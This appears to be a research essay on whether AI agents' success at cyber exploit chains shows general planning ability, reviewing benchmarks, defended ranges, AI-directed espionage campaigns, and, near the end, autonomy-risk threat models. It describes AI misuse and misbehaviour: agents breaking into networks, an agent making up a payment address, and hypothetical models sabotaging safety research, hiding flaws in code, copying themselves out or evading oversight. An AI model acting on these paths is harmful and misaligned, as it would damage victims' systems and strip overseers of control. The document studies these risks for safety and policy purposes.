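Such a gap can have causes other than poor planning. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, examined 550 failures, found misplaced mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them, and described the agent as showing "strong planning but weak execution capabilities". An agent that chooses its steps well but carries them out clumsily will still have a short horizon. The tasks were easy for people, who took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time. Epoch AI notes that the best AI systems of the time succeeded on a little over 40%, yet could quickly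 find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

A short horizon in one field is weak evidence against a general planning ability. Tesla's slow progress is even weaker evidence, because its driving system is not a language-model agent and METR thinks its competitor Waymo is probably far ahead.

The video results show that length can be a bad measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take many more steps. Price can also be a bad measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

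METR's estimates are rough. For benchmarks that report only an overall score, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for software tasks. On a coding benchmark where success fell more steeply, this assumption made progress look faster than it was.

METR also warns that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do better on them. Benchmark designers may favour fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

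### Similar growth from a common cause

Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age, so the two correlate strongly across a whole school, even though having bigger feet doesn't improve a child's vocabulary. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation disappears.

AI models improve in a similar way. A newer model is usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which can improve its security work, programming and mathematics together even if it uses different skills for each. Epoch AI found that its index of general capability began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came around the time reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

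Reinforcement learning may work by making models better planners, as a supporter of the general-ability view could argue, but we would see similar growth rates even if it didn't.

The cyber and software estimates also overlap, because METR's task suite includes cybersecurity and both organisations measured many of the same models. The close match is also recent. AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months would have made cyber progress look about half as fast as software progress.

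METR also had little data for some task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR has since enlarged the suite.

### Cyber and general capability

Asking whether a model that is unusually good at cyber is also unusually good at everything else is more useful than asking whether all models improve over time. Epoch AI found a seven-month cyber lead for Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, using an index of about fifteen benchmarks. On the same index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a test on smart contracts.

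Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index, which combines many kinds of benchmark, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 when the trend stood at 160.1, so it was about five weeks behind. The 90% interval for that gap runs from about three months behind the trend to one month ahead.

GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have been further ahead of the trend in cyber than in general capabilities. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch AI drew the general trend, since 5 of the 13 models that define it are "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro was a little over a month ahead of that trend.

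Mythos Preview has no score on the public general index. Todd writes that outsiders think its score would be on trend, but that on Anthropic's version of the index it represents about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader of Todd's newsletter objected that both estimates use the same data from Anthropic.

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. That trend covers only Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 was about two months behind Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry, so Mythos Preview's general lead over the industry might have been closer to three months. Its lead in cyber could be larger, but the interval for that lead, 3 to 13 months, is too wide to be sure.

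If a model's lead on cyber tests were no larger than its lead on a general index, its success at exploit chains would look like a by-product of general improvement. A larger lead on cyber tests would mean that something had helped with those tests in particular. That could be extra security practice, or better planning if the general index consisted mostly of short questions. An index of long tasks outside security would help to decide between these explanations.

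General capability predicts exploit success fairly well. The table lists Epoch AI's general scores and the ExploitGym counts for the six models that have both.

| Model | General index | Exploits in ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 4 |

The two rankings would be identical without Opus 4.7. We would most expect that model's ranks to differ, because Anthropic had experimented with reducing its cyber skills and it often gave up early. But the general scores are uncertain by about two points either way, which is enough to reorder the models in the middle.

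Exploit counts also rise much more steeply than scores. GPT-5.5 scored four points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap equal to about three and a half months of frontier progress, but produced ten times as many exploits. The step-reliability view predicts this kind of jump, because small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a chain.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is a more interesting exception. It scored 149.2 on the general index, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 150.0 and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 146.9. Its results on AISI's separate cyber tasks are consistent with that score, but it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. Long attacks may require something that the general index barely measures, although one model is weak evidence for this.

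Downloadable models as a group show no particular weakness in cyber. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them, GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was about seven months behind on the general index. We might expect a much larger gap in cyber if it were a largely separate skill that only a few companies trained for.

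A model's ability can also vary across closely related fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on the software index, by 164 to 167. Researchers call such unevenness "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, which would preserve differences that are lost in a single average score.

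A large jump in general capability offers another way to test whether chain success depends mainly on general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index. The score expected from the earlier trend was about 168, which puts the model roughly five months ahead. If chain success does depend mainly on general ability, Fable 5.2 should also be about five months ahead on the cyber index, provided that its safeguards are off during the tests.

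### Research work inside AI companies

AI research is a useful comparison because agents now do a lot of it, and much of it is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks its researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a task counts as a success only if nobody had to intervene.

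| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. In METR's formula, the odds of success are

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long as those in the shorter one, so dividing the odds for the shorter band by the odds for the longer one gives 2^β. For October, β comes out at about 0.66. Taking 2.8 hours as the typical length in the shorter band gives a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes.

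The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, close to the rates for cyber and software. But it is still much shorter than METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 11.3 hours in June even with cheating scored as failure.

Some of that gap comes from the measurements. METR times people who are new to a project, so a task that takes one of them a day might take an OpenAI researcher an hour or two. A researcher may also step in when the agent would have managed alone. The growth rate is uncertain too, because it is based on two months of data, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned which tasks suit agents, agents would succeed more often even if the models had not improved.

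Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If both kinds of task took people equally long, and the same β applied, the agents' horizons on them would differ by a factor of about 40. But the tasks that involved watching for problems may have been shorter.

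Still, a general planning ability doesn't produce equally good results across one company's computer work. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the order of the results either, since engineers can test code that runs a model, at least for errors and speed. Writing that code may require more knowledge of a large existing system.

These rates don't measure how much planning the agents did. According to an earlier OpenAI report, covered in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents still rarely did high-level planning between January and August. More than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents may have rarely planned because they were bad at it, or because researchers preferred to do it themselves.

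Interviews suggest that this division of work has begun to shift. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff still criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Having a useful idea differs from planning a project, but deciding which experiment to run next involves some of both.

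Anthropic measures a different kind of delegation, the share of work led by its model Claude. It counts work as led by Claude when Claude completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure. A supervised agent can also rely on a person to notice a bad plan.

### Long work that is easy or hard to check

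On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Mathematics of this kind takes many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. It revised fourteen others.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that agents are good at long work only in security. But they fit the broader domain-skill view as well as the general-ability view, because a program can check a formal proof as easily as an exploit.

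Agents have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. The player builds a deck over a long run, so a card that helps now may be a burden later, and losing one battle ends the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models struggled to win at first but were winning over 90% of runs six months later. This is good evidence of planning outside security, since an agent can't go back and change its deck after a defeat. But the runs were at the game's base difficulty, the rules are fixed, and players have written a lot about which cards work well together.

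Models did less well at Epoch AI's own work. Researchers there gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether AI could automate the organisation. In October 2026 they concluded "not yet". No program can decide whether an article addresses the right question or a graphic conveys its point, so the agent has to judge its own work as it goes. Eleven tasks are too few to show whether the models failed because of poor planning, poor taste or missing knowledge.

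METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people assessed the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be unusable, perhaps because its documentation is missing or its code doesn't fit the rest of the project. An agent that stops once the tests pass hasn't planned for everything the user needs.

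In a recent assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI cautions that these gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

Running a business involves unclear goals and slow feedback. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes an AI agent that ran a small shop at Anthropic. It sometimes told customers to send payment to an address it had made up, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. The simulated business in Vending-Bench went wrong in a similar way. Both examples are too old to show what agents can do now, but they still illustrate well a failure that exploit tests rarely allow, in which the agent keeps working without any sign that the project has already gone wrong.

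### How to test for transfer

Researchers could look for a shared ability by comparing many models. For each model, they would need a success rate on exploit chains, a success rate on long tasks outside computing, a general capability score and a release date. They would then check whether models that do unusually well on chains, given their capability score and release date, also do unusually well on the other long tasks.

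With a single factor held fixed, the calculation is a partial correlation:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Here x is success on chains, y is success on the other long tasks, and z is general capability. Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with z. The partial correlation is then (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so general capability would account for the whole relationship between success on chains and success on the other tasks.

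The result would depend on what went into the general score. If that score already included long tasks, holding it fixed would remove the planning ability the researchers were looking for. They should therefore build the score from short questions that test knowledge and reasoning. A clearly positive partial correlation would then suggest that exploit chains and other long work share something beyond knowledge and reasoning. That might be planning, but it could also be persistence or careful record-keeping.

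There are probably too few models for a firm answer. Wang and colleagues tested seven on ExploitGym. With that many, a partial correlation controlling for general capability and release date would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 31 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

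A training experiment could get around this problem. Researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks with many dependent steps and another copy on short tasks from the same field, using the same amount of computing power for each. They would then test both copies on long and short tasks in a different field. The short tasks matter because either kind of training might make a model generally more careful or better at using tools.

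Let L be the success rate on long tasks in the new field and S the success rate on short ones. The effect of interest is

(L_chain − L_short) − (S_chain − S_short)

where the subscripts show which training the copy received. If the copy trained on chains succeeded at 30% of the long tasks and the other copy at 22%, while both succeeded at 62% of the short tasks, the effect would be 8 percentage points. That would be evidence that practice with dependent steps had taught the model something it could use elsewhere. An effect near zero would favour the domain-skill view, provided that the training had worked and the copy trained on chains had improved at new chains in its own field.

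Researchers should run the tests in several fields that are progressively less like the training, such as other programming, then formal mathematics, then work that only people can judge. If the effect appeared in mathematics but not in work that only people can judge, the model would probably have learned to use clear feedback over many steps. That result would not show that it can plan an event or a field study.

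A developer that doesn't want to produce a better hacker could use training tasks from fields other than security. It could train one copy of a model on long projects and another on short tasks, then test whether the first copy finishes more of a cyber range.

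## Whether the results hold against defended and real targets

Most of the attack chains that agents have completed were on networks where nobody was trying to stop them. AISI says its early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. Each attack also starts with the attacker already connected to the network. One range, The Last Ones, simulates what AISI calls a "small, weakly defended company network". AISI therefore could not say for sure in April 2026 whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

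Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on in December, is closer to a real company. According to Zorz, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Its machines run software that detects and blocks attacks, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators work from a dedicated computer. The agents began with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part.

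Neither a person nor another AI responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well on simulated machines, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud login services and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate.

Some of these differences probably made the attack harder. A forgotten server or an employee who reuses passwords can give an attacker a way in, so an ordinary company with a security team might still be an easier target than Zero Energy.

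### Why a noisy step matters for planning

The five-step chain described earlier, with ten options at each step, takes at most 50 tries if the agent gets feedback after each one. On an undefended range, the agent can have them all. Now suppose that each try has a chance d of setting off an alert that ends the attack. The chance of getting through N tries is

(1 − d)^N

If d is 5%, an agent that needs all 50 tries has about an 8% chance of finishing. An agent that rules out most of the bad options in advance, and so needs only ten tries, has a 60% chance. Without a defender, both agents would finish every time and get the same score.

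A defender also makes it more important to compare whole routes rather than single steps. Suppose the historian can reach her box through a staff corridor, where a guard has a 20% chance of stopping her, or through six public counters, where each clerk has a 2% chance of rejecting her papers. The counters are the better choice because her total chance of failing there is 11%. With fifteen counters it would be 26%, and she should take the corridor, even though each counter is still less risky than the guard.

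But to beat a defender, an agent has to know how to plan and also what sets off an alarm. Agents seem to be weaker at avoiding detection than at other security skills. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must both have been about avoiding detection, since it averaged 100% on the challenges in other areas. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on long scenarios but was barely better at avoiding detection.

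### Exploits with standard defences on

Mitigations make exploits harder to build, often by adding steps to the chain, but they don't detect attackers. Wang and colleagues reran every ExploitGym task that a model had solved with mitigations off, this time with them on. The table shows the number of successes before and after, and the share that still succeeded.

| Target | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
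|---|---|---|
| Applications and libraries | 107 → 25 (23%) | 71 → 10 (14%) |
| V8 browser engine | 38 → 17 (45%) | 27 → 3 (11%) |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 (25%) | 22 → 8 (36%) |
| All | 157 → 45 (29%) | 120 → 21 (18%) |

GPT-5.4 kept 3 of its 54 successes. The other four models had 38 successes between them and kept none.

The mitigations widened the gap between the two best models. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without mitigations and 2.1 times as many with them, as the step-reliability view would predict for longer chains. However, GPT-5.5 stayed ahead on the Linux kernel. The counts there are small, but they suggest that knowledge of particular targets mattered too.

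The reruns probably overstate the mitigations' effect. An agent that succeeds once on a difficult task may fail the next time even if nothing has changed, and Wang and colleagues did not report a rerun with the mitigations still off. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit at all. At that rate, it would have repeated about 105 of its 157 successes here in a rerun with nothing changed. The mitigations would then account for only the drop from about 105 to 45, which is still large.

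A smaller bias runs in the other direction. Models did not get a second attempt at tasks they had failed with mitigations off, so the counts with mitigations on may be slightly too low.

The reruns made the tasks harder, but the agent could still reset its target and try again after a mistake. Some of the exploits that still worked got past a mitigation partly by repeated guessing. The browser target was also only the V8 engine, without the rest of the browser. The results therefore show that agents can sometimes complete a harder chain, but not that they can do so when someone might notice the failed attempts.

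### Tests with an active defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same network in their work on dynamic cyber ranges. The defender could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond to them. On two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best of three defensive set-ups cut the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero. On a range modelled on a military network, the attacker compromised all 16 machines when it was alone and none when it faced a defender. On a range modelled on a company, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and advanced a third as fast when it faced a defender.

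A smaller model called alias2-mini defended as well as the larger model in several tests, but not on the company range. There it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, but then failed to change the login details and locked itself out. The faster detection didn't help without an effective response, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The attacker's failures on these ranges don't necessarily show that it planned badly. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that AISI's range results can't show whether a model failed because it lacked security skills or because it couldn't sustain a plan. On a defended range, the agent may also have failed because the defender caught it or because the defender closed every route before the attack began, in which case even a perfect planner would fail.

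*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows more clearly how much the outcome depends on the network. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in 20 runs, ten on the company range and ten on the military range, with instructions to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender got a 30-minute head start, and the two agents then competed for about five and a half hours. The attacker broke into the company range in all ten runs, taking between 2 and 12 machines. On the military range, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of the hacking group or defending model.

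The defender may explain only part of the military results. In the group's earlier work, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over a military range, apparently the same one, and about 4 hours to take over the company range. Even unopposed, an attacker with five and a half hours would probably not have taken over the whole military range.

Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and kept scanning the same things. The repetition looks like poor planning, but it could also be a memory problem, like the one that caused repeated scans in the group's earlier sessions with the same model.

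The attackers also adapted to their opponents. In 8 of the 10 company runs, they took over the defenders' management software and used it for the attack, a tactic that none of the hacking-group profiles had suggested. This was a flexible response to an unfamiliar situation, but noticing a useful tool requires less foresight than building a route around a defender.

Most of the researchers behind these two studies work for Alias Robotics, which supplies alias2-mini to customers, so it has an interest in showing that AI defenders are effective. The attacking model in the studies is also much less capable than the Astra models that beat Zero Energy.

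### What happens when alerts build up

Another experiment accidentally showed that penalties can severely hinder an attacker. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product from their employer, Horizon3.ai, on a network of eight machines protected by a commercial Microsoft product. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs caused the Microsoft product to treat the machines as high-risk. It then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions, so several runs in a row produced almost no results.

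Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts after each experiment to get useful measurements. Most agent tests similarly give every attempt a fresh start. Against a real company, a failed attempt can alert defenders and make the next one harder, so repeated attempts may raise the chance of success much less than they do in tests.

But real defences are often less effective than this. Prinos and Brush cite a test of eleven commercial products in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. They also cite an analysis of tests on 37 vendors' products, which found that the products tend to split a chained attack into separate alerts, none convincing enough to justify a response. In another study they cite, security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks.

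The value of d in the formula for noisy steps could therefore be close to zero for many companies. An agent that searches clumsily might succeed against them, and its success would be hardly better evidence of planning than success on an undefended range.

RAND argued in June 2026 that evaluations need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It reasoned that agents were close to solving all the available CTFs and might soon solve AISI's passive ranges too, and that tests of attack alone leave out the help defenders get from AI. RAND acknowledges that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that beats a defender that has locked itself out has achieved much less than one that beats an experienced team.

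### Real systems and human testers

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested agents on a copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live version but held no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see.

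One model found a chain of five independent steps that let an ordinary user access other people's work and data. It used less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the problem.

This is better evidence than a completed range in one important way, because nobody had designed the system as a puzzle with a planted route to find. The chain was also unlikely to be in the model's training data, since it depended on mistakes in AISI's own set-up. The agent had to discover that several separate weaknesses could be combined.

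The exercise doesn't show how reliably an agent could do this. Both the automated agents and a security researcher working with a model found the underlying mistake. AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed or which model found the chain. The agents also began inside the system, as they do on most ranges.

The models were less good at judging what they had found. When AISI had them review the platform's source code, they reported many serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, sometimes because another part of the code already dealt with them. This method was the easiest to start but became the most labour-intensive because the reports took so long to sort. An agent that misjudges flaws like this would waste many steps on a real target, and each step could get it detected.

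AISI's basic alerting system flagged none of the automated agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to gain other users' permissions. Such repetition is typical of search, so a team that acted on those alerts would have hindered search more than careful planning. AISI reports what the systems detected, but not whether an alert ever stopped an agent.

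Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which ARTEMIS, a system that coordinates several agents, outperformed 9 of 10 human participants on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A network that large suits a system that can run agents in parallel, because they can search many machines at once. The ranking doesn't show how many of ARTEMIS's findings required a long exploit chain, so it could have beaten most of the people by searching more widely instead of planning further ahead.

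RAND's comparison involved less experienced people. In an earlier study, novices and technically skilled participants had up to eight hours to work on a set of CTFs with help from 2025 chatbots. They almost never solved the harder ones. When RAND gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

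That is a large change in who can carry out such an attack, but it is weaker evidence about planning. The agents used newer models than the chatbots, could run commands themselves, and were compared with participants who were mostly not security experts. Any of these could explain the result even if the agents plan no better than a professional.

### Attacks that people directed

Real attacks have run without human help for decades. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) gives the example of worms, programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves and date back to at least 1988. A worm follows a sequence of steps that its author fixed in advance, so autonomy alone is not evidence of planning. To judge whether an AI-assisted attack shows planning, we need to know how much of the sequence the AI chose itself.

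AI apparently made few of the decisions in the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single capable operator who directed every stage and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to explore hundreds of servers and develop exploits faster. CSIS considers this breach more typical of current attacks than the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

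In that campaign the AI made many more of the decisions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the attackers set the strategy and built a harness in which Claude Code did most of the work. Within each stage, Claude decided what to examine next without waiting for instructions. It moved through victims' networks and adjusted its approach when it met unexpected systems. A person directed the final transfer of stolen data. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

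This is evidence that an agent can choose steps on real networks, where a mistake might have consequences. But Guru and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They also don't describe how closely the victims were watching their networks.

It is also unclear whether the attackers' harness or Claude divided up the work. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, people set the objectives and rough constraints, and the campaign reached Anthropic as thousands of small, plausible security tasks. If the harness created those tasks, much of the planning happened outside the model. Claude did much more of the planning itself if it worked them out from a broad objective. According to the two accounts, both the harness and the model contributed, but the accounts don't establish how much each did.

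The share of tasks an AI performed doesn't show how much of the planning it did. CSIS notes that the agent reportedly carried out most of the tasks in the espionage campaign. But an assistant who makes 90 of an election campaign's 100 phone calls from a list hasn't planned 90% of the campaign, and a few decisions by other people may have determined everything the assistant did.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) briefly describes a later case, in which suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. It doesn't specify which decisions the tools made.

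Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, people used Claude to develop attack tools, usually malicious software. In only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, did people use it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Four categories of later-stage activity, including such movement and data theft, together made up 8.7% of observed actions.

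Most of these attackers therefore used AI to prepare individual parts of an attack, and much less often to carry out a chain. This pattern reflects what the attackers asked for, which may be less than the models could do. The sample may also underrepresent the later stages, because an account that Anthropic banned early might never have reached them. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

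The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rating combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the harm done, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean AI was choosing more of the steps. Better detection may also explain part of it.

Counting techniques doesn't reveal the AI's role either. Several low-risk attackers used more techniques than the group behind the espionage campaign, which used 30. Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue has no entry for an AI that changes its attack path or links the stages of an attack without human involvement, so the totals can't show how often this happened.

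## What chain success says about autonomy risk

In the campaigns described above, people told agents to attack. Autonomy risk concerns harmful actions that nobody asked for, so it depends on more than whether an agent can carry out an attack.

### Capability, inclination and opportunity

An agent causes this kind of harm only if it can (capability), tends to try (inclination) and has the access it needs (opportunity). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Mythos Preview, similarly estimates first how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking by AI agents, also treats strong capabilities and a propensity to use them as separate conditions for loss of control.

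Exploit tests measure capability. The evaluators ask for the attack and provide the access, so a high score can't be used to estimate how often an agent would attack without being asked.

Even a very rare inclination can matter when a company runs many agents. If each run has a chance q of turning into an unsanctioned attack, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in N runs is

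1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in 10,000 and there are 20,000 runs, this comes to 86%. Cutting q a hundredfold lowers the result to 2%, with no change in the model's hacking skill.

Planning ability and inclination may still be connected, as Cohen and colleagues argue. Anthropic raises the related possibility that rewarding long-horizon planning in training could in theory produce a general tendency to seek power, even if every reward was for a harmless result. The company looked for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking and found none that scored highly. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the theory is right, the tendency could also arise from tasks that look harmless.

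### What the threat models require

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, and how strong those abilities would have to be. It lists abilities such as hiding from oversight, planning and acting alone in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. *SysAdmin* cites a list that adds situational awareness, self-replication and AI research. The table combines the two lists and compares them with exploit tests.

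| Ability | Do exploit chains test it? |
|---|---|
| Planning and acting without help | Yes |
| Breaking into computer systems | Yes |
| Gaining money and computing power | Only by taking over machines |
| Copying itself and keeping the copies running | No |
| Hiding its actions from overseers | Seldom, since most ranges have nobody watching |
| Knowing its own situation, such as whether it is being tested | No |
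| Pursuing a goal for weeks despite obstacles | No, the longest runs take a few days |
| Resisting attempts to regain control | No |
| Doing AI research | No |

An agent may not need to chain exploits to cause serious harm. Anthropic considers six ways a model could do so from inside the company. In four of them, the model does its ordinary work dishonestly, by doing poor safety research (in general or on chosen projects), hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Exploit skill matters most for the other two, in which the model copies itself out and operates alone, or keeps running inside the company without permission. A model that wanted to sabotage safety research would already have access to it and might never need to break into anything.

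### Self-replication

AISI's benchmark RepliBench covers some of the abilities that exploit chains leave out. Its tasks fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and staying there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later stages.

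RepliBench scores these parts separately, but a real attempt would need them in sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. Agents that finish long cyber ranges have shown that they can join many steps together, so this is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2025. But finishing a range doesn't show that an agent can do the particular steps that the models failed on RepliBench.

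These scores also don't measure whether a model is inclined to replicate itself. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate itself in reality, or that it would try without prompting. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) points out that earlier studies had mostly measured capability, often by instructing the model to replicate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes newer tests of replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component abilities, not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

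A model's size is another obstacle to self-replication. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who considers it infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to copy itself from machine to machine, because it needs so much computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that such a model will soon spread across the internet, but it is less reassuring about a model that stays on its developer's computers and uses them for something the developer didn't ask for.

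### How the companies' frameworks treat the two risks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. These frameworks usually list cyber ability and autonomy as separate risks, but the evidence for them overlaps.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks cybersecurity separately from AI self-improvement, and it connects self-improvement, rather than cybersecurity, with human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control.

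A high cyber rating can trigger protections against the model itself as well as against malicious users. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, concludes that "High" cyber capability probably requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. This makes sense because a model that is good at hacking is better able to get around its developer's controls, although the rating doesn't show whether it would try.

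OpenAI has since revised its rules. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that when OpenAI tested its Astra model in August 2026, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It now monitors the written reasoning of Astra-class models whenever they have access to tools, and one reason it gives is their possible cyber ability, which here serves partly as a proxy for autonomy risk.

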